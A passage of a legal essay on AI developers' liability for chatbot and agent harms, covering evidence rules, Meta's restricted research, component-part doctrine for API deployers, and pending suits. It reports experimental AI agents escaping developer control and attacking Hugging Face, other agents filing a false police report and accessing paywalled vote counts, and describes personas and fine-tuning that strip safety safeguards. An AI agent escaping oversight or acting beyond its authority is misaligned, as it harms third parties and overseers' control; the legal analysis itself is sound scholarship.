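The killing in Greenwich shows how the two rules could treat similar cases differently. Suzanne Adams's estate is in state court, so it could use the October 2025 update to argue that ChatGPT's design was defective. Her son's estate is in federal court, where it generally could not. Even in the state case, the judge would have to tell jurors to ignore the update when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent. If Judge Schulman held that ChatGPT is a service and dismissed the strict liability claims, the families would also be unable to rely on *Ault*.

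Federal courts also disagree about whether Rule 407 applies to product liability suits. Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses* reports that the appeals court for Colorado and several neighbouring states has refused to apply it.

The federal and California rules cover only changes made after the injury in question. The October 2025 update came about six months before Mathias Habib died, so neither rule would stop his father from using it as evidence. Kristie Carrier can use OpenAI's April 2025 rollback for the same reason. Developers keep changing their chatbots while new injuries occur, so the same fix may be inadmissible in one family's case and important evidence in another's.

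That makes it risky to leave a known fault in place. *Rationale*, a chapter of a treatise on evidence, suggests that after an accident, a lawyer would tell the owner of dangerous property to repair it, because the accident has put the owner on notice. A developer that keeps facing new suits has even more reason to fix known faults.

Telling customers about a fault can be riskier than fixing it. Texas Rule of Evidence 407, *Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect. A developer that emailed its Texan subscribers about a dangerous fault might therefore give them evidence for a lawsuit.

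The EU's new Product Liability Directive works differently from Rule 407 but has a similar effect. Under the directive, a court cannot find a product defective solely because the manufacturer later released a better version or an update.

### The weak protection for research

Rule 407 often does not cover the investigation that leads to a repair. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a case about a logging machine that caught fire, a federal appeals court held that the rule covered the repair but not the investigation before it. If OpenAI analysed a dead user's chats and then added a safeguard, a court that took the same approach could exclude evidence of the safeguard but admit the analysis.

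Companies have asked judges to recognise a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let them withhold candid reviews of their own mistakes. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge refused to give a malpractice plaintiff the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patients' care. Few courts have extended the privilege far. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other good reasons to carry them out.

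California's state judges cannot create such a privilege. The Court of Appeal held in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) that only the legislature can add privileges and that it had not added this one. The legislature has protected hospitals' peer review records, but AI developers have no equivalent.

Developers can rely more safely on lawyer-client privilege, because a lawyer can advise against a study before there are any findings to disclose.

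### Meta's research after the 2021 leak

Meta is the best-documented example of a technology company restricting research on its users. In 2021 Frances Haugen, an employee, leaked internal studies of the company's effects on users. Six current and former researchers have alleged that Meta then used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

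Jason Sattizahn, one of the six, told senators in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that lawyers blocked entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge. He said they also edited the results in nearly every report he published internally after the leak. Meta denied that lawyers edit results and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies themselves, under restrictions. The number of studies does not settle the dispute because it does not show which questions the researchers could ask.

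Court records support part of the researchers' account. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, examines four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to produce all four documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes legal privilege from advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and did not rule that Meta had committed any misconduct.

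Meta called the discussions routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. But in August 2026, jurors in a federal trial in California heard that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teen safety to minimise its chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". The chief executive said this was news to him, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*.

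Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and kept them privileged, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The Los Angeles court held that the privilege covers advice about future research and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. In July, D.C.'s highest court let Williams's order stand because her decision was not a "clear and indisputable" error, a much weaker endorsement than ruling that she was right, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

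The California approach matters more for the coordinated ChatGPT cases. If OpenAI's lawyers advised against a study of suicidal users, the families might never see that advice, but they could tell jurors that the company had not done the study.

Liability may not be the only reason Meta restricted research. The leak also caused bad publicity and congressional scrutiny. A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research private because people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Still, the references to investigators and litigation risk suggest that Meta acted at least partly out of fear of legal action.

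Despite the restrictions, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by more than 50 attorneys general, while denying wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The privacy group EPIC notes that the states had relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications. The lawyers' edits also became evidence. A cautious lawyer might still conclude that Meta should have done less research, but a jury may judge a company that hid a danger more harshly than one that studied it.

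### Hospitals that disclose their errors

New malpractice claims fell after the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, although doctors have long feared that admitting mistakes would invite lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the rate dropped from 7.03 to 4.52 claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters, or about 36%. They could not show that disclosure caused the drop, partly because malpractice claims also declined elsewhere in Michigan.

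Other results are mixed. Ho and Liu found that malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with laws that stop plaintiffs from using a doctor's apology as evidence, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. *Breaking the Silence* reports that after Pennsylvania passed a disclosure law in 2002, the rate of claims did not change, but settlements were much larger when the hospital had disclosed the error. Those settlements may simply reflect more serious injuries.

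Despite good results elsewhere, most hospitals had not adopted these programmes when David Mayer described their introduction at ten hospitals in *A systems approach to communication and resolution program implementation*.

The hospital evidence suggests that openness doesn't have to lead to more claims, but only part of it applies to AI. Michigan offered patients compensation when it disclosed errors, and apology laws kept some of what doctors said out of court. A developer that publishes a finding about its chatbot usually offers no compensation and has no such legal protection. Its blog post can also alert thousands of potential plaintiffs, whereas a hospital discloses an error to a single family.

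### What AI developers have published

Published measures of AI developers' openness are a poor test of whether lawsuits discourage research. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The fall coincided with the first wave of chatbot suits, but the scoring criteria and the set of companies also changed that year. Four of the 13 companies scored in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) were new to the index, and all four finished in the bottom half.

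*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford HAI, reports that Mistral's score on a transparency index fell from 55 to 18, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Mistral, a French developer, had the larger fall even though it is not a defendant in the main chatbot injury suits, so something other than these suits must explain much of the decline. Competition is one possibility, and copyright suits give developers a separate reason not to discuss their training data. The index also measures what companies disclose, so it would not count a study that a company ran and kept private.

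OpenAI's conduct is better evidence against the worry that liability discourages safety research. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, the company published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. It has also published information about how its agents behave. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued in October 2026 cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa brings a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents.

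These disclosures show that lawsuits have not silenced OpenAI, but lawsuits may still have had an effect. In October, the company did not say how often the old model had failed in ordinary use, the figure the families would most want, though it may have had other reasons for leaving that out. Its disclosures about Hugging Face are also weaker evidence, because Hugging Face could have made the attack public itself. Outsiders also cannot tell which studies OpenAI decided not to run.

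### The cost of not looking

A developer that avoids research can still lose in court, because failing to test can itself be negligent. Inadequate testing helped support punitive damages against the tampon maker in *West*. After the March 2026 social media verdicts, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* quoted advice that "you should have metrics if you have a safety program."

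The strength of this incentive depends on the legal theory. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has a fault that would cause $100 million of harm. A $2 million study would find the fault if it exists, and a $10 million repair would then prevent 80% of the harm.

In a negligence case, suppose the families have a 30% chance of winning if the developer did no study. If it did one, they have a 60% chance of recovering for the remaining $20 million of harm, because the study proves what the developer knew. Under strict liability, assume they always win. The developer's expected costs would be:

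| | No study | Study and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $15 million | $13 million |
| Strict liability | $50 million | $17 million |

Under negligence, the study saves the developer only $2 million, and if the families' chance of winning without it were below 26%, the developer would be better off not running it. Under strict liability the study saves $33 million, because not knowing about the risk is no defence. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would leave the families with only a negligence claim, and would therefore weaken the developer's incentive to run the study.

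The example also assumes that nobody has been injured yet. If the model had already hurt people, the study could help them sue too, so the developer might be more reluctant to investigate even though the injuries gave it more reason to do so.

Courts can reduce developers' incentive to stay ignorant of harms by making it easier to prove that a developer should have run a test. But a developer that never studies distressed users can rely on *Valentine* and argue that nobody knows what a study would have shown. That argument will be more convincing if outside researchers can't study those users either.

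### Protected reports, safe harbours and compulsory tests

One remedy is to let companies report dangers without allowing plaintiffs to use the reports as evidence. Federal highway law gives this protection to information that states compile to identify dangerous roads for certain safety programmes. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a case about a fatal crash at an intersection, the Supreme Court upheld the protection but ruled that it did not cover accident reports that police had collected for their own purposes.

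A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of an incident while leaving the chat logs and routine test results available to families. California's SB 53 protects less, because plaintiffs can still seek developers' incident reports in discovery. A broader privilege would encourage developers to be more candid, but would also hide what may be a family's best proof that the company knew of the risk.

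A legislature could create a more selective safe harbour for research, one that bars plaintiffs from using a study only if the developer published it promptly and corrected the fault. A company that found a danger and did nothing would get no protection. Deciding what counts as a correction would be difficult, because a model may become less sycophantic without becoming safe for someone in a crisis.

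In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a different kind of safe harbour, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test models in good faith. These researchers wouldn't be liable for the problems they find, and their findings would make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have known. But they usually can't see users' conversations, so they would still miss much of what a developer could learn.

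Compulsory testing addresses the worry more directly, because developers could not choose whether to look for harm. If every developer had to run the same tests on long conversations with distressed users and publish the results, those results would still be evidence, but no developer could gain an advantage by cancelling the study.

Current disclosure laws only partly do this. SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risks, but the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law will require annual reports on how often chatbots refer users to crisis services. That number will be a poor measure of harm, because it could rise if more users were in danger or if chatbots got better at detecting them.

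Settlements like Meta's may be another way to get better information. Meta's gives an independent auditor access to raw data and internal documents, according to Bansal and Hendrix. An injunction would also prohibit misleading statements about safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The states suing OpenAI could ask for similar terms. But the auditor's reports on Meta will apparently be confidential, so parents would have to rely on officials to act on them.

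## Who is liable when another company's app runs on the model

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps instead of ChatGPT. If one of those people is hurt, a court will have to decide whether the app's maker, the model's developer or both should pay.

### What each company controls

An app usually sends requests to another company's model through an interface called an API. The company that builds the app is called the deployer. Suppose a start-up offers a companion app. Its staff write a persona, a set of instructions telling the model to play a particular character. When a user types a message, the app adds the persona and some stored facts about the user, then sends everything to the developer's servers. The model writes a reply, the start-up's filter checks it, and the user reads it under the character's name, possibly without ever learning who trained the model.

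| | Developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Sets them in training | Cannot see them, but may be able to pay for extra training |
| Persona | Receives it with each request and can screen it | Writes it and can change it at any time |
| Memory | Receives only the facts the app sends | Stores the facts and chooses which to send |
| User's age | Usually does not know it | Can ask for it or check it |
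| Access | Can cut off the whole app | Can cut off one user |

Neither company has all the relevant information. The developer may process a message about pills without knowing that a 13-year-old wrote it. The start-up may know the user's age but not how the model behaved in the developer's tests. Some business customers also arrange for the developer not to keep their conversations, so the developer may have no log to examine after a death.

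### The component-part rule

American courts have long dealt with similar divisions of work in suits over valves, tyres and raw materials. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if a defect in the component caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the supplier is not liable, because the drafters thought it unfair and inefficient to make suppliers scrutinise products they had no role in developing.

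The California Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012). Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs on an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and later died of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves, but the asbestos he breathed came from other companies' insulation and replacement parts. The court rejected the family's negligence and strict liability claims, despite their argument that his exposure was foreseeable. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of the products. The US Supreme Court's broader view of the duty to warn in *DeVries* does not bind California courts on state law.

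A developer could use *O'Neil* to argue that a persona is another company's work, and that the developer is not liable just because it could foresee that someone would write a dangerous one. A plaintiff could reply that the model itself wrote the harmful words, whereas the pumps in *O'Neil* released no asbestos of their own.

*Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016) supports that reply. Flavio Ramos, a foundry worker, developed lung disease and blamed fumes and dust from the metals, plaster and minerals he worked with. The suppliers invoked the component-part rule, but the California Supreme Court refused to apply it because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves had injured him when he used them as the suppliers intended. A user who reads a model's output almost unaltered is in a similar position. But an app's persona can change that output far more than a foundry changes the hazards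 of molten metal. The ruling also removed only one defence, so Ramos still had to prove a defect or a missing warning.

The start-up could not avoid strict liability by blaming the model. In California, the maker of a finished product is liable for its defects even if they come from a part another company supplied.

### Google's role in *Garcia*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway applied section 5 to Google. Character Technologies had its own model, so it was not an ordinary API customer. Garcia alleged that the company's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. In 2023, Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing and specialised chips.

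Conway wrote that Google would not be a component supplier merely because the start-up had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. Conway held that this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in the integration. She contrasted it with a case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker and a court still found no substantial participation.

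Conway also allowed Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up to proceed. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Internal Google research on LaMDA's dangers made knowledge plausible. Conway distinguished Google's assistance from Twitter's in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists who used its platform the same way other users did. Google's services, by contrast, were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had allegedly tailored them to the start-up's needs.

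Google responded that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The parties settled, so no jury evaluated either account.

A typical API provider sells the same model to thousands of companies on standard terms and may never speak to the people who build a given app. Its role is closer to that of the platforms in *Taamneh* than to Google's alleged role in *Garcia*, so *Garcia* gives little support for claims that such a provider took part in designing the app or knowingly helped its maker. But an API provider is easier to sue than Google was in one respect, because it plainly supplies the model. The main dispute would be whether the model was defective.

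### One companion app with three possible faults

Suppose a 16-year-old user of the start-up's companion app dies by suicide after the character approves of his plans, and the court accepts that the model is a product. Liability would depend on where the fault lay.

If the persona is harmless but the base model tends to endorse hopelessness in long conversations, the developer is probably liable for a defective component, and the start-up for selling an app that contains it. In *Gonzalez v. Autoliv*, a California appeals court applied the risk-benefit test to the maker of an airbag part, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability*. The developer would therefore bear the same burden of proof as the maker of a finished product.

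An expert could look for the source of the fault by rerunning the conversations with and without the persona. If harmful replies appeared in 20 of 1,000 runs with the persona and 19 of 1,000 without it, the persona would explain very little, but if the counts were 20 and 1, it would explain most of the harmful replies.

In a different version of the case, the start-up instructs the character never to admit that it is an AI, suggest outside help or break role. Without those instructions, the model would have offered a crisis line. The start-up is the obvious defendant here, because it created the danger and could have removed it by deleting a few lines.

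The developer's position depends on how easily those lines defeated its safeguards. Developers can train a model to follow certain safety rules even when a deployer's instructions conflict with them, so a plaintiff could argue that a model that abandons its suicide safeguards to stay in character is defective in itself. That argument would be strong if a single sentence was enough to defeat the safeguards and the developer marketed the model for role play, but weaker if the start-up had tried 50 wordings before finding one that worked. *Operational Agency* similarly argues that a user who deliberately gets around robust safeguards may relieve the developer of liability, although the defence is not absolute.

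A developer that published the dangerous persona as a template would be more exposed to liability. In *O'Neil*, the court said the case might be stronger against a manufacturer that had specified the use of a defective part, but it did not decide the question.

The start-up might instead remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the start-up's own examples, such as thousands of romantic dialogues in which the character never refuses anything. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that removing safeguards this way should reduce the developer's liability and increase the deployer's or user's.

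That is a sensible starting point, but developers often sell fine-tuning as a service and run it on their own servers. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service was enough to undo much of its safety training. Even harmless examples weakened it somewhat. A developer that sells such a service would struggle to argue that the loss of safeguards was unforeseeable. Foreseeability alone was not enough for liability in *O'Neil*, but a developer that carries out the training and hosts the result does much more than the pump makers did. It could also test the altered model before letting the start-up use it.

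How a court divides the damages matters because the start-up may be unable to pay its share. Suppose a jury awards $10 million, of which $2 million is for financial losses and $8 million is for the loss of the boy's companionship, and assigns 70% of the fault to the start-up and 30% to the developer. In a California negligence case, the family could collect all the financial losses from the developer but only 30% of the rest, for a total of $4.4 million. Under strict liability for a single defective product, the developer could owe the full $10 million, because under *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997) each company in the chain of distribution is liable for all the damages. That gives the developer another reason to argue that its model is a service rather than a product, or that the persona was a separate cause.

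Families may struggle to prove which company contributed what to the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from the law on cleaning up polluted land, so that each contributor would be liable for a share unless it proved that its share should be smaller. Colorado's 2026 AI law divides liability between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault, but only in certain discrimination cases, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains.

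### Usage policies, monitoring and the power to cut off access

A developer's contract with a deployer usually bans dangerous uses and may require the deployer to reimburse the developer if someone sues. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that such a contract can affect which company bears the risk of liability. But the injured user never signed the contract, so it generally can't take away the user's claim. The promise of reimbursement is also worth little if the deployer is bankrupt.

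A developer can cite a ban it enforces as evidence of care, but if it ignores violations, the same ban shows that it foresaw the danger. Monitoring, like safety research, can prevent harm but also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use.

An API provider differs most clearly from an ordinary parts supplier in its power to cut off access. A pump maker loses control of its pumps when it ships them, whereas an API provider handles every request and can refuse the next one. It can also scan personas automatically, so the drafters' concern about scrutinising other companies' products has less force. Reading all of a deployer's conversations would be harder to justify, because users of a therapy app, for example, have good reason to expect privacy.

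Plaintiffs have begun to base claims on a developer's power to suspend access to its model. The complaint over the Florida State University shooting alleges negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to someone unfit to use it. Rinkerman explains that the claim relies on OpenAI's ability to suspend the shooter's account. A family could bring the same claim against a developer that let a deployer keep using its model while knowing the deployer was breaking its rules, though no court appears to have accepted such a claim for an AI model.

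Developers have more protection against claims that they failed to warn users. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by warning the company that buys from it, if the supplier reasonably relies on that company to pass the warning on. A developer could reasonably rely on a hospital chain with its own safety staff, but it would have a harder time defending its reliance on a two-person start-up that forbids its chatbot persona from mentioning outside help.

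### The FoloToy bear

A case from November 2025 shows how quickly a developer can act against a deployer. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. On 13 November the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics and explained where to find knives, pills and matches. The next day PIRG said OpenAI had told it that FoloToy was suspended, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025). FoloToy also paused sales and began a safety audit.

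Nobody appears to have sued over FoloToy's bear, and PIRG's findings came from tests, not an injury. If a child had been hurt, FoloToy would have been an easier defendant than OpenAI. An adult who asks where people keep matches should get an answer, so the bear's answer to that question does not show that GPT-4o was defective. The danger came mainly from putting the model in a toy for small children without adequate limits. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI helped design the bear, so a claim that it substantially participated in the integration would probably fail.

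A negligence claim might do better. OpenAI said its rules against endangering minors apply to every developer that uses its API and that "we monitor and enforce them", according to 80 Level. But a consumer group, not OpenAI, publicly exposed the problem. A plaintiff could argue that a company monitoring its customers should have noticed a toymaker sending it children's questions. OpenAI could answer that it cannot tell from a short question about matches who is asking.

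AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the bear later went back on sale, and Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that OpenAI seemingly restored FoloToy's access. If a child were hurt now, OpenAI would be in a different position because it knows what FoloToy's product once did. Its best defence would be evidence that it had checked FoloToy's changes before restoring access.

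### The suit against xAI and Stability AI

At least one pending suit seeks to hold a model developer liable for harm done with another company's app. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), which makes the model Grok. They allege that a man used an app running on xAI's model to turn real photographs of them into sexual images. He had not used Grok directly. According to SFist (2026), they claim that xAI licensed its technology to outside developers in a way that let it distance itself from liability.

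The plaintiffs also allege that these apps send customers' requests to xAI's servers, according to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. If so, xAI's computers produced the images, and the plaintiffs could compare the company to the suppliers in *Ramos*. But they rely largely on federal statutes about child sexual exploitation and trafficking, so a judge could decide much of the case without applying the component-part rule. No ruling had emerged by early December.

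xAI has pressed the opposite view of responsibility in a suit of its own. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to create child sexual abuse material, the first such case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. A user's guilt does not settle the developer's liability, because a court can hold both responsible. It does help a developer argue that a criminal's deliberate act was the real cause.

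That same month, the Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant. Stability releases its Stable Diffusion image models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. It cannot screen requests to a copy on someone else's computer, cut off an abusive app or recall the model. A plaintiff would therefore have little basis for challenging Stability's monitoring, and would have to focus on how the company trained the model and why it released it.

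The lawyers allege that Stability trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse images. They also say it introduced stronger restrictions in a later version, then removed them from the next release because the restricted version was less popular. If they can prove this, the restricted version would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative design, because Stability had already built and released it.

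An open-weight developer could cite Conway's statement that Google did not supply a component just by making similar technology public. The comparison is weak because she was describing a company that builds its own model from published ideas, whereas an app that runs Stable Diffusion uses the parameters Stability trained. The developer has a better argument if someone downloaded a sound model and removed its safeguards by fine-tuning. But a plaintiff could reply that the developer knew people would do this and should have kept dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that is harder to undo than training the model to refuse.

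### The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the manufacturers of defective components. If the base model makes a companion app defective, the user can claim the full amount from either the developer or the start-up, and the two can settle their shares afterwards. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished app, which would help it in the persona example. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability, which could cover a start-up that removes the safeguards by fine-tuning. Contracts between the companies cannot reduce what they owe the user.

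The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A start-up that builds an exempt model into a paid app is still liable for the model's defects. A company that releases weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for the exemption.

The proposed AI LEAD Act would put more of the liability on developers. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg. A family would then have to recover from the developer, which is usually the richer company. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

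Under the bill, a substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters features such as the system's purpose or function. If a start-up secretly removed the safeguards, that would probably qualify. But if it used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer had authorised at least the method, so the start-up could argue that the change was not a substantial modification. Personas raise the same difficulty, because a developer that sells a model for role play expects deployers to write characters. It would have to show that it did not anticipate one that keeps a suicidal teenager from getting help.

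## Whether the same rules fit AI agents and catastrophic harm

A chatbot harms people through the words its users read. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can also harm people who have never used an AI model. If a model contributed to a disaster, the victims could number in the thousands, and their combined losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

| | Suicide after chatbot use | Agent break-in | Mass-casualty event |
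|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt | A user and the user's family | A company or public body with no link to the developer | Thousands of strangers |
| Does the developer owe them a duty? | Probably | Probably, if its own system did the damage | Uncertain, if an attacker misused the model |
| Does a criminal's act intervene? | No | Only if someone told the agent to break in | Yes, unless the system acted on its own |
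| Can victims recover purely financial losses? | Rarely an issue | Often not | Mostly not |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes | Usually | Probably not in full |

### The 2026 agent incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and that it later admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

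Besides the OpenAI incidents, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which three other nonprofit groups joined, cites two involving Anthropic's models. One was a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the other was access to Georgia vote counts that were behind a paywall.

California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

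The financial penalties could be tiny. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would pay at most $200,000 for 80 incidents if each counted as one violation. The total could be much larger if a judge counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading safety claim.

Iowa's separate count on agent testing, which Bernard and Hendrix describe, could be more useful to later plaintiffs than the deception claims Iowa shares with seven other states. Iowa might win on that count even if a judge found OpenAI's public statements too vague to mislead anyone.

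### A break-in victim's claim for damages

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its losses, it would hardly matter whether ChatGPT is a product. Strict product liability applies to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was still testing these models. Judge Conway's reasoning on negligence in *Garcia* would help Hugging Face more than her product ruling, because OpenAI, like the defendants in that case, created a risk that it could control.

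California's general duty of care protects strangers as well as customers. But in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a company usually has no duty to protect people from a danger it did not create. OpenAI can use that rule in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where a user did the shooting. The rule would help OpenAI much less if its own AI agents carried out an attack.

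OpenAI would also struggle to call the attack unforeseeable after saying that every major lab has identified the problem. Its argument about the missing safeguards is better. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections when it experiments with models, but a developer may have to do that to find out what a model can do. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI isolated and monitored the test well enough.

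The biggest obstacle may be that the loss is purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers when a four-month leak drove thousands of people from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty in negligence to protect those businesses from purely financial losses. By the same reasoning, a start-up that lost sales because Hugging Face was offline would probably recover nothing.

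Hugging Face itself would have a stronger claim if the agents had damaged its files or disabled its servers, because it could not rely on unwanted access alone. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of emails to its staff through the company's computers, because the messages had not damaged or impaired the system.

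The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue for some financial losses, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. But the act generally requires a defendant to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and it expressly excludes suits over negligently designed software. OpenAI could argue that it never intended its agents to enter anyone's system. Hugging Face might ask a court to attribute the agents' actions to OpenAI, much as the law attributes an employee's actions to an employer, but no court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's actions can be attributed this way.

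Product liability would become relevant again if the agent had been released. Since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), bystanders in California have been able to sue over defective products they did not buy. That would help someone whose home caught fire because an agent misused a heating system, but not a company that lost only money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar gap, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover data used for professional purposes.

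### California's AB 316

A developer might argue that an AI agent, like an independent person, made its own decision and so broke the causal chain. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars that defense for any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system. Kristie Carrier cites the statute in her suit over her daughter's death. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to an article by the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

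AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new liability. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence or another wrong, and the developer can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted which vulnerability its agents would find, or that Hugging Face had protected its systems poorly.

Judges may find it hard to separate these permitted arguments from the prohibited one. A developer cannot use "the model decided to do it" as a defence, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect the model to do it. Whether that argument is believable will often depend on the developer's test results.

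The same law applies to businesses that use AI agents. If a shop's AI purchasing agent broke into a supplier's database, neither the shop nor the developer could defend itself by blaming the software, though each could still blame the other.

### Attacks that people carry out with a model

If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause of the deaths. That argument worked for fertiliser manufacturers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the victims' claims, partly because the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing.

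A careless company can still be liable, though, when someone else's crime causes the harm. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines and Boeing by people harmed on the ground. He reasoned that a hijacking was the kind of danger that airport screening and secure cockpit doors were supposed to prevent.

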